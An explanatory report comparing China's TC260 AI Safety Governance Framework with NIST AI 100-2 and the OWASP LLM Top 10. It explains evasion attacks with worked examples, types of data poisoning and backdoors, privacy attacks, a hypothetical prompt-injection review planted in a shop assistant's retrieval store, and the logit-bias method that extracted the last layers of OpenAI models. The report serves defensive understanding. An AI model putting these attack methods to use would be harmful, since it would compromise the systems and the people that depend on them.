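# Technical vulnerability categories in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, compared with NIST AI 100-2 and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

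## The three publishers and how they classify AI risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that classifies AI risks and pairs them with countermeasures. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released the first edition in September 2024 and has issued a new one each September since. Part of each edition covers technical vulnerabilities, which are flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing systems that make an AI system fail or give an attacker a way in.

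Outside China, engineers and security teams are more likely to work from two other documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes NIST AI 100-2, a classification of attacks on machine learning. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The three documents overlap a good deal, but they use some of the same words for different things, largely because their publishers wrote them for different purposes.

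### Who writes the documents, and for whom

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but for the framework it takes direction from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260 issued the 2025 edition with the national computer emergency response centre and acknowledged contributions from research labs, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the drafters of the 2026 edition, so the regulator's staff also help to write the guidance.

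TC260's intended audience is less obvious. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) states its aim as consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and TC260 supplies an official English text. But Sheehan and Singer read the 2025 edition as written mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. TC260 launched that edition at the CAC's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, even though the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away, and the first edition had already led to new Chinese standards. The 2026 launch at the same event fits their reading, as does the practical focus of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which gives separate guidance to people who develop models, deploy applications, run them day to day, or use them.

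NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The current edition of NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research. Its six named authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the network equipment company Cisco, and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. They wrote it mainly to provide a shared vocabulary for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. Security engineers and machine-learning researchers had been using different terms for the same attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues want later standards and practice guides to start from one set of definitions.

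Volunteers produce the OWASP list through the foundation's GenAI Security Project. The project grew out of the original Top 10 and took its present name because its work had spread well beyond one list (OWASP, 2025). According to OWASP's *Project Governance*, anyone interested can join, and contributors gain a say in decisions through sustained work. Hundreds of security experts contributed to the 2026 edition. It is intended for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them (OWASP, 2026).

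Companies that sell AI security products sponsor the project, and some also contribute to the list. OWASP (2026) welcomed four new sponsors and published endorsements from several vendors when it announced the 2026 edition. The ranking calls for some care because a vendor gains when the threat it guards against ranks high. But a vote among hundreds of people dilutes any one firm's influence, and the 2026 edition adds a check against recorded incidents.

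### What force they have

None of the three documents is a law. NIST AI 100-2 states that its guidance is voluntary and does not have "the force or effect of law". It also does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the organisation's circumstances. OWASP cannot compel anyone to follow its list, and its influence comes from people using it. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 list in the first 48 hours.

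The Chinese framework is also voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it, but it has much closer ties to a regulator. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed the 2026 edition on state television. In China Daily's English excerpts, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. The Chinese text, which the city news portal Hangzhou Net carried as 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compares it to a ruler that the regulator can hold up against a company. A firm that checks itself against the framework first avoids surprises when an official does so, and it can show customers that it followed the guidance. This is one scholar's account of how officials could use the document.

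A company that deploys a customer-service chatbot, for example, would start with the guidance for deployers, then go through the risks in the framework's second chapter and look up the matching countermeasures in the third, which TC260 arranges in the same order. An appendix would help it grade how serious its case is. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, described the checks that should follow in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. The company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator re-examines a sample.

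In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden malicious behaviour in open-source components, and the strength of a model's safety guardrails. The framework includes categories for these risks, but companies still have no settled way to show that they have dealt with them.

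Chinese guidance also tends to become binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a separate voluntary guide, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. The record so far supports them. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, says that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC chose to hold back from new binding laws and keep its influence through TC260's yearly updates. A category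 in the Chinese framework may thus become a test that a product has to pass, which neither NIST nor OWASP can require on its own authority.

### The basic vocabulary

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until the outputs come closer to what the developers want. The finished weights are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model, and anyone who alters them can change what it does. The model is then deployed, which means it is used on new inputs. NIST AI 100-2 bases much of its classification on this division between training and deployment, because an attacker who can tamper with training has quite different options from one who can only send inputs to a finished model.

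NIST AI 100-2 separates predictive AI, which assigns a label or number to an input (such as "spam" or "not spam"), from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Language models are generative AI. The text that goes into a language model is called the prompt. The company running the application usually puts its own instructions before the user's question, and the model receives it all as one continuous text.

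Many applications add a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches whenever a question comes in. The software copies the best-matching passages into the prompt so that the model can answer from them. A company can update the store in minutes without retraining the model, and so can an intruder who gains access to it.

An agent is a model that plans steps and acts through tools, for example by browsing the web, sending email or running commands on a computer. An agent that goes wrong may therefore delete a file or make a payment, whereas a chatbot would just produce bad text.

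This report also distinguishes between weakness, attack, impact and risk. Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant whose retrieval store includes customer reviews. The assistant can't reliably tell information in a review from an instruction, which is a weakness whether or not anyone exploits it. An attack occurs when someone posts a review instructing the assistant to send buyers to a fake payment page. The impact is that customers follow the link and lose money.

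Risk combines the chance of such an event with its consequences. Vassilev and colleagues adopt a definition of risk as the extent to which a possible event threatens a system and the severity of the outcome. The same weakness carries far less risk in a shop where only employees can write to the store. Some weaknesses do harm without an attacker. For example, the assistant may invent a refund policy and anger a customer.

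The publishers' headings do not all distinguish between built-in flaws, hostile acts and harmful results. TC260 uses "risk" for nearly everything it lists, including all three kinds of entry. OWASP's ten "risks" are similarly mixed, while NIST's entries are almost all attacks. Two headings can therefore concern the same event but describe different parts of it.

The Chinese word *anquan* in the framework's title covers both safety (freedom from accidental harm) and security (protection against hostile acts). TC260's official English title uses "Safety", while the lawyer Mark (2024) uses "Security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Both translations are defensible, and the framework covers both subjects.

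### Three ways of sorting

TC260 sorts risks by their origin. The 2026 edition treats AI as a technology, a tool and a science, with a group of risks for each. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself. Application risks come from misuse and abuse of AI as a tool. Derivative risks, a group TC260 added in 2025, come from AI as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence. They cover its effects on society, the environment and ethics, and the possibility that humans could lose control of it. TC260 divides inherent risks further by whether the flaw lies in the model, the algorithm, the data, or the computing facilities and running environment.

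Applying this method to the shop means looking for the faulty part. The malicious review is a fault in the data, and following the review's instruction is a fault in the model. A case can therefore fit two categories in the framework, and readers will choose between them according to which part they propose to fix.

TC260 grades severity separately from its list of risks, and the order of the entries does not show which is worst. The grade depends on the application's purpose, the system's capability and how widely people use it, so the same flaw can get a low grade in a game and a high one in a hospital. This also leaves TC260's own priorities unclear. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the 2025 edition and wrote that how the Communist Party ranks them is an open question.

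NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, focuses on the attacker and classifies each attack along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge. The goal might be to disable a service, make it produce wrong results, or extract private information. Capabilities are what the attacker can control or access, such as part of the training data or only a way to send queries. Knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the system completely, through gray-box attacks, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows almost nothing about its inner workings.

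The attacker in the shop example targets a generative system after deployment and wants it to produce results that serve a fraud. The attacker only needs to be able to post a review and does not need to know the model's internals. This description is more useful to a tester than "a flaw in the data" because it specifies what the tester must be able to do to repeat the attack. The drawback is some repetition, because one technique can serve several goals. The NIST index therefore lists some attacks, such as data poisoning, under more than one heading with the same identification number.

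NIST AI 100-2 focuses on attackers and deliberately excludes failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, so it has no category for the invented refund policy. It also leaves conventional break-ins at the computers that host AI to older cybersecurity classifications. These exclusions usually explain why TC260 has a category that NIST lacks, and the absence does not imply that NIST considers the problem unimportant.

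OWASP ranks ten risks to applications by how urgent its contributors think they are. A vote among practitioners determines most of the order. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the latest edition, reports that recorded incidents now count for a quarter of the weighting. A developer at the shop would work down the list, checking whether each entry applies to the product. The list is less suited to showing how entries relate to one another, and because it stops at ten, a missing risk may have ranked just below the cutoff.

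OWASP also divides its subject between two lists. The Top 10 for LLM Applications treats the model as a component of software, and a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its entries to nine other frameworks, to help readers who must answer to several. According to Invicti, the nine include two NIST publications, but not NIST AI 100-2 or TC260's framework.

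### The editions, 2023 to September 2026

The year in a title doesn't always match the year of publication. NIST's "E2023" edition came out in January 2024, and OWASP released its "2025" list in November 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* counts OWASP's 2026 list as the third version, excluding the separate list for agents.

| Published | Publisher | Edition | Status, September 2026 |
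|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OWASP | Top 10 for LLM Applications, first edition | Replaced |
| January 2024 | NIST | AI 100-2 E2023 | Replaced |
| 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Framework 1.0 | Replaced |
| November 2024 | OWASP | Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 | Replaced |
| March 2025 | NIST | AI 100-2 E2025 | **Current** |
| 15 September 2025 | TC260 | Framework 2.0 | Replaced |
| December 2025 | OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | **Current** |
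| August 2026 | OWASP | Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | **Current** |
| 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Framework 3.0 | **Current** |

NIST's current edition is thus about eighteen months older than TC260's, and agents developed quickly in the interval.

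## The first NIST and OWASP lists, 2023 to early 2024

OWASP's first list for language models began as one person's project. In the spring of 2023 Steve Wilson, chief product officer at the software security company Contrast Security, found plenty of research on AI security but little organised work on LLMs. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls using ChatGPT to summarise that research and then draft a top ten in the format of OWASP's older list for web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, version 0.1 took a weekend, and the OWASP foundation approved the project in May.

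Nearly 500 experts then joined, more than 125 of them as active contributors. They wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds to pick ten. Paganini (2023), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*, reported the release of version 1.0 on 3 August. OWASP (2023) published version 1.1 on 16 October, with these entries:

| Entry | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
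| LLM01 Prompt injection | Text from a user or an outside document makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| LLM02 Insecure output handling | The application passes the model's output to other software unchecked, for example by running it as code |
| LLM03 Training data poisoning | Someone tampers with the data the model learns from |
| LLM04 Model denial of service | Expensive requests slow the service down or run up its bills |
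| LLM05 Supply chain vulnerabilities | Software, models or data from a supplier contain a flaw or a malicious change |
| LLM06 Sensitive information disclosure | The model's answers reveal confidential data |
| LLM07 Insecure plugin design | An add-on accepts unsafe input or has weak access controls |
| LLM08 Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs |
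| LLM09 Overreliance | People trust wrong or unsuitable output without checking it |
| LLM10 Model theft | Someone copies a private model, either from its files or by querying it |

OWASP's list gave training data poisoning, model denial of service and model theft separate entries, and its next edition revised all three. The poisoning entry covered tampering at any stage of training, such as a competitor planting false documents where a developer will collect them. It also covered cases where a user's confidential text ends up in the training data by accident. Such cases involve no attack, so OWASP was already using "poisoning" more loosely than security researchers do.

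The denial-of-service entry dealt mainly with the context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle at once. An attacker can flood a model with inputs that just reach the limit, or plant text on a web page that leads an AI tool to keep requesting more pages. OWASP recommended limits on input length, the number of requests and the resources each request can use.

OWASP's model theft category included a break-in at the company's file store, a leak by a disgruntled employee, and an outsider training a new model on the original model's outputs. The first two are weight theft and the third is model extraction. They call for different protections, because securing the files does not stop a paying customer from querying the model.

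### NIST's edition of January 2024

While OWASP's volunteers were voting, NIST was collecting comments on a draft that Vassilev and colleagues had circulated in March 2023. The draft had three families of attack (evasion, poisoning and privacy) and no separate part on generative AI. The final edition, which Vassilev and Oprea wrote with two researchers from the security company Robust Intelligence, added a part on generative AI and a fourth family, abuse.

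Abuse means using a generative system for a purpose its owner did not intend, such as writing hate speech or malicious code. Attackers often do this through prompt injection. The family has no counterpart in predictive AI, presumably because a model that only sorts email into two folders, for example, has few other uses.

The four families overlap because evasion and poisoning are methods, whereas privacy and abuse are attackers' goals. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers poisoned a training set to learn private facts about it. When NIST announced the edition, it warned that no foolproof defence existed yet.

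### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to an input x, and let d be the change. The attacker wants the smallest change that produces a different label:

minimise ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

The bars stand for the size of the change. Researchers often measure it as straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm) or as the largest change to any single number in the input (the ℓ∞ norm). In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label t, and the condition becomes f(x + d) = t.

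A very simple spam filter shows how this works. Suppose it counts the sales words (x₁) and the links (x₂) per hundred words of a message, and computes a score:

s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10

The filter blocks any message with a score above zero. A message with two sales words and two links per hundred words scores 6 + 8 − 10 = 4, so the filter blocks it.

The spammer needs to lower the score by 4. The smallest change in straight-line distance reduces both features in proportion to their weights, w = (3, 4). Since ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the change is d = −s·w/‖w‖² = −(4/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.48, −0.64), which has a length of 0.8. The new message, (1.52, 1.36), scores 4.56 + 5.44 − 10 = 0 and gets through. To keep the largest single change as small as possible, the spammer would instead lower both features by 4/7, or about 0.57.

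With only two features, the edit is fairly large. But an image classifier might have 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel. Suppose every pixel has a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and the score is again 4. If each pixel shifts by 0.004 in the direction that lowers the score, the small changes add up to a reduction of 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.004 = 4. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each shift is about one brightness level out of the 256 in an ordinary digital image, which no one would notice.

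Researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind on linear spam filters in 2004 and on neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation, in 2013. There is no short formula for the best d in a neural network, but an attacker who has the model can compute its gradient, which shows how the result responds to a small change in each part of the input. Unlike the gradient of the spam filter's score, which is (3, 4) everywhere, a network's gradient varies from one input to the next. A standard method, projected gradient descent, therefore takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each step and pulling the input back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit.

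The changes can also work on physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers that kept a classifier from recognizing a road sign. Other settings restrict the attacker more, because an edited malicious program must still run and an edited spam message must still advertise its product.

Three defences had held up reasonably well by January 2024. Adversarial training adds examples altered by attacks, with their correct labels, to the training data. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee against changes below a certain size. Formal verification proves that no change within a given limit alters the label, but it requires too much computation for large networks. The first two usually make the model less accurate on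 normal inputs.

Many other proposed defences failed. Vassilev and colleagues list one group of researchers who got past ten detection methods, another who broke seven defences, and a third who broke thirteen. The defences had often seemed effective only because their inventors tested them against attackers who did not know the defences were there.

### Why the attacker's knowledge matters

The spammer above knew the numbers 3, 4 and −10, which makes the attack white-box. A gray-box attacker might know only that the filter adds up weighted features, but can work out the numbers with three queries if the filter reports its scores. An input with no sales words or links scores −10. Raising x₁ to 1 gives −7, and raising x₂ to 1 instead gives −6. Subtracting −10 from each of these scores gives the weights 3 and 4, so the attacker now has white-box knowledge of the filter.

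A black-box attacker does not know what kind of model they are attacking, and a careful provider may return only "spam" or "not spam". The attacker can still make small changes to the input and see when the answer flips. This takes more queries, though Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

A provider can hinder an attacker who can only query the model by hiding the scores, limiting the number of queries, or monitoring for suspicious series of queries. None of these measures works against an attacker who has the weights, because they can run the model on their own computer as often as they like. The model itself then has to withstand the attack, so adversarial training is more relevant than query limits. Developers who publish their weights should assume white-box attackers from the start.

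Keeping a model secret also gives it only limited protection. Changes to an input that fool one model often fool another, so an attacker can train a substitute, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and send the results to the real target. For language models, the substitute may be a free, openly available model, since researchers have found strings of text that break the safeguards of such models and also work on closed ones.

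For these reasons, white-box tests are useful even when no outsider has the files. They show how the system holds up in the worst case. If a provider tests only through its public interface, the results may depend more on how long the tester keeps trying than on how robust the model is.

However, an attacker's knowledge of a system is different from their control over it. Someone who can read the training data may be able to design a better attack, but they need write access to poison the data.

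### Four kinds of poisoning

Poisoning happens during training. Vassilev and colleagues divide it into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning.

**Availability poisoning** makes a model worse at everything. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary email. A filter trained on these messages could no longer properly separate spam from ordinary email. Developers usually notice such an attack because accuracy falls sharply. They can prevent it by removing unusual examples before training, or by training several models and using the majority result.

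**Targeted poisoning** changes the result for a few chosen inputs. A spammer might want the filter to block one competitor's newsletter, which would barely change its overall accuracy. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by submitting copies of the newsletter marked as spam. Often, though, someone else does the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it. The attacker then needs "clean-label" examples, which are correctly labelled but still push the model towards the wrong decision.

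Targeted attacks are particularly hard to stop. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model, is a partial remedy. It helps against a handful of poisoned records, but it protects less as their number grows, and it makes the model less accurate.

**Backdoor poisoning** trains a model to give a wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. In the 2017 experiment BadNets, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choice. The trained model put any image with the patch into that class. Later experiments used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. The attacker has to plant the examples in the training data and later show the trigger to the trained model.

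Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they do not include the trigger. Some tools try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, but they generally assume a fixed pattern, and newer triggers change with the input. Vassilev and colleagues also mention theoretical work on backdoors that no test could find. If those prove practical, a company could rely only on controlling access to the model and checking its suppliers.

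**Model poisoning** changes the model directly. If someone lowers the spam filter's weight on links from 4 to 1, the message that scored 4 now scores 6 + 2 − 10 = −2 and gets through. Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a central server combines their updates. One dishonest participant can send a harmful update. A supplier can also tamper with a model before handing it over, which OWASP's 2023 list classed under supply chain vulnerabilities.

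These categories also overlap, because the last describes an attack's route and the others its effect. For instance, a malicious update in federated learning can plant a backdoor.

Large language models are vulnerable to poisoning because their developers collect training text from across the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment that caused targeted failures by poisoning 0.001% of an uncurated dataset. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to poison them cheaply by buying an expired domain on the list and putting new content there. The dataset's publisher can guard against this by listing a digital fingerprint of each page for downloaders to check, but pages that their owners have legitimately updated also fail the check.

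### Privacy attacks

NIST's third family covers attempts to learn secret information by using a model. Membership inference, data reconstruction and property inference target the training data, and model extraction targets the model itself.

**Membership inference** determines whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The simplest method works because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. Suppose the average error on the training data is 0.2. An attacker who measures an error of 0.05 on someone's record would guess that it was included, while an error of 0.9 would lead them to guess that it wasn't. In more elaborate methods, the attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the record and some without, and compares how they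 behave.

**Data reconstruction** recovers the records themselves. If a company publishes the total pay of a ten-person team, and later the total for the same team without one member, the difference is that member's salary. Real attacks solve many such equations together. Language models can leak data more directly, because they memorise some of their training text. Given the beginning of a passage, a model may continue it with the email address or phone number that came next.

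**Property inference** reveals a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of people in it who belong to a certain demographic group. It does not expose individual records, but the owner may have wanted to keep that fact confidential.

Differential privacy offers the strongest protection against membership inference and reconstruction. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether a given person is in the data. Smaller values of ε require more noise, which makes the results less useful.

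Developers often choose large values of ε. Vassilev and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. That corresponds to a factor of roughly 330 million, which is a very weak guarantee. The actual protection may be much better, since the theory assumes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend that developers attack their own models to measure how much information leaks.

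Differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects training records rather than the model's weights. It has also done poorly against property inference in several studies.

### Stealing part of a production language model

**Model extraction** was easy with the spam filter, which had three parameters, but a large language model has billions. Vassilev and colleagues reported in January 2024 that researchers had shown exact extraction to be impossible, and that even copying a model's behaviour is computationally intractable in general. Attackers could still make approximate copies, or learn about a model from physical signals such as the electromagnetic emissions of the computer running it.

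Two months later, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities recovered exact information from commercial models through their public interfaces. They targeted only the models' last layer.

A language model chooses its next word from a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt p it first computes a hidden state g(p), a list of h numbers. The last layer is a matrix W that turns these into one raw score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

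logits = W · g(p)

A final step converts the logits into probabilities. The model's width, h, is much smaller than l. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

The attack exploits this difference. Only h numbers determine a list of 32,000 logits, so the list can vary in at most h independent ways. Similarly, a point on a tabletop has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers fix its place on the table, and anyone with enough points can work out that they lie on a flat surface. Carlini and colleagues sent more than h random prompts, stacked the resulting lists of logits in a matrix, and counted its independent directions to find the width.

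Rounding errors make the count inexact, so the team calculated how strongly the outputs varied in each direction and looked for a sudden drop. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, the drop came after 2,047 directions, one short of the true width of 2,048. The result was within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

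The same calculation also recovers W, up to an unknown h × h matrix G, because W · g(p) equals (W·G) · (G⁻¹·g(p)). Replacing the last layer W with W·G, and changing the layer before it to compensate, leaves the model's answer to every prompt unchanged, so queries cannot distinguish the two versions.

Commercial services did not show customers the full list of logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens into the top five next to a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the bias. If the bias is 20 and the interface returns −0.1 for a boosted token and −5.1 for the reference, the token leads by 5 with the bias and would trail by 15 without it. Repeating this four tokens at a time gives the whole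 list of logits, relative to the reference.

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
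| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. Extracting ada's layer took fewer than 20 million queries. To check the result, they found the matrix that best aligned their copy with the real layer. The typical remaining error was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix in their tests on open models.

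The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 2% in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and 0.4% in the 65-billion one. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it, although the width gives a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The experiment is more important for showing that a public interface could leak exact weights for a few dollars.

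The blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which shares its title with the paper, describes how providers responded. The team had found the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted the use of log-probabilities and the bias setting in the same query. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were not exposed to this attack.

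The restrictions made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues had also developed versions that need no log-probabilities. The best of these used 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, about fifteen times as many. It still needed the bias setting. Removing that setting would have stopped every version in the paper, but customers who use it to control a model's output would have lost it.

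In *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 in queries. They also pointed out that customers could use the technique to detect when a provider has changed a model without telling them.

Carlini and colleagues doubted that their method would extend to a whole model, because the earlier layers are not simple matrix multiplications. Later in 2024, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* covered the theory of copying complete models through queries, but for a much simpler class that includes the hidden Markov models used in early language processing. Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describes a paper in which researchers recovered the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI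 and Google. A competitor could train a model on this reasoning text, although the attack does not reveal the original models' weights.

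## China's first framework, September 2024

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, eight months after NIST's edition. It describes 13 inherent risks and 13 application risks, most of them in one to three sentences. The inherent risks fall into three groups: models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. The AI systems group covers the development tools, computing facilities and supplies that a model depends on. TC260 did not separate attacks from accidents, but its descriptions are clear enough for the last column below to do so.

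| Group | Risk | What can go wrong | Does it take an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Explainability | Nobody can trace how the model reached an output, so errors are hard to correct or to pin on anyone | No |
| | Bias and discrimination | Designers' prejudices or poor data lead to discriminatory results | No |
| | Robustness | Changing conditions or hostile interference make the system perform worse | Not always |
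| | Stealing and tampering | Someone copies or alters the model's parameters, structure or functions | Yes |
| | Unreliable output | The model presents invented content as fact | No |
| | Adversarial attack | Someone crafts inputs that mislead the model | Yes |
| Data | Illegal collection and use | A company gathers data without consent or misuses it | No |
| | Improper content and poisoning | The training data include unlawful or harmful material, or someone tampers with them | Not always |
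| | Unregulated annotation | Incomplete guidelines, unqualified staff or mistakes produce wrong labels | No |
| | Leakage | Careless handling, break-ins or trickery expose data | Not always |
| AI systems | Defects and backdoors | Someone exploits a flaw or a hidden function in development tools, interfaces or platforms | Yes |
| | Computing infrastructure | Someone uses up computing resources, or a threat spreads through the infrastructure | Yes |
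| | Supply chain | Another country's restrictions cut off chips, software or tools | No hacker, but a foreign government |

### Faults, legal breaches and attacks

Only four of the 13 items always need an attacker. The online shop from earlier could run into several of the others without one. Suppose it trains its support assistant on customers' chats without asking them, which is illegal collection. A contractor labels some complaints as praise, which is poor annotation. The assistant then invents a refund policy, and nobody can work out why. NIST's classification covers none of these problems.

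The robustness and adversarial attack items overlap because one describes a weakness and the other a way to exploit it. A road-sign classifier that fails in snow lacks robustness. If it fails because someone put stickers on the sign, the case fits both items, since TC260 counts resistance to malicious interference as part of robustness.

Backdoors fall under even more categories. TC260 mentions backdoors injected into a model in its stealing and tampering category, and backdoors in development tools in its defects category. An attacker can also create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which belongs to the data group. A company that finds a backdoor therefore has to know how it got there before it can classify it.

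### Unlawful content and poisoning in one item

The second data item combines two problems that have little in common technically. The first is training data that comes from too narrow a range of sources or contains illegal or harmful content, which for TC260 includes false, biased and copyright-infringing material. The second is data poisoning by an attacker.

A pirated novel in the training data is a legal problem even if the model works perfectly. A poisoned example may be lawful, accurate and correctly labelled, as in the clean-label attacks that NIST describes. A filter for forbidden content would catch banned political or pornographic material but probably not the poisoned example. Unlawful content is therefore a job for lawyers and content reviewers, while poisoning is a job for security staff.

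Chinese content rules may explain why TC260 grouped unlawful text with poisoned text. The law firm DLA Piper, in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), reads the framework as encouraging companies to screen training data and output for material that conflicts with the country's socialist ideology or could be used to manipulate public opinion. A regulator with that aim would see both kinds of text as material that developers should keep out.

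The wording affects comparisons with other lists. If a Chinese company reports that it has dealt with "improper content and poisoning", it may have removed banned material without checking for poisoning attacks.

### Where prompt injection would fit

TC260's official English text does not use the term "prompt injection" or mention retrieval stores or agents. By September 2024, OWASP had ranked prompt injection first for 13 months, and NIST had included it since January 2024.

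Two phrases come close. The robustness item refers to malicious "inductions", which could include talking a model into something it should refuse. The leakage item lists "deceptive interactions" as a cause of leaks, which would cover a user tricking a chatbot into revealing private data. The term "adversarial attack" could also fit, because TC260 defines it broadly enough to include any crafted input that manipulates a model.

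The malicious review in the shop's retrieval store could therefore be classified under adversarial attack or robustness, and also under leakage if it made the assistant reveal customer records. But a developer working only from Framework 1.0 would not learn from these items that ordinary readable text can carry the attack, and could easily test for altered images and strange inputs without testing for this.

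### How weight theft works

TC260's item on stealing and tampering covers a model's "parameters, structures, and functions". It includes outright theft and inversion attacks, which infer hidden information from a model's outputs. Model extraction needs only queries, but stealing the actual weights requires getting into the developer's systems, gaining permission to read the files, and moving them out.

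*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 methods for carrying out parts of an AI model theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published cases. Most of the methods are also used in other kinds of break-in. An intruder can exploit outdated software, trick an employee out of a password, find a less protected copy of the files, bribe an insider or walk into the building. Only five methods are specific to AI, and two of those, model extraction and training a new model on the old one's outputs, don't require the files. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of the methods against real systems, though not necessarily to steal AI models.

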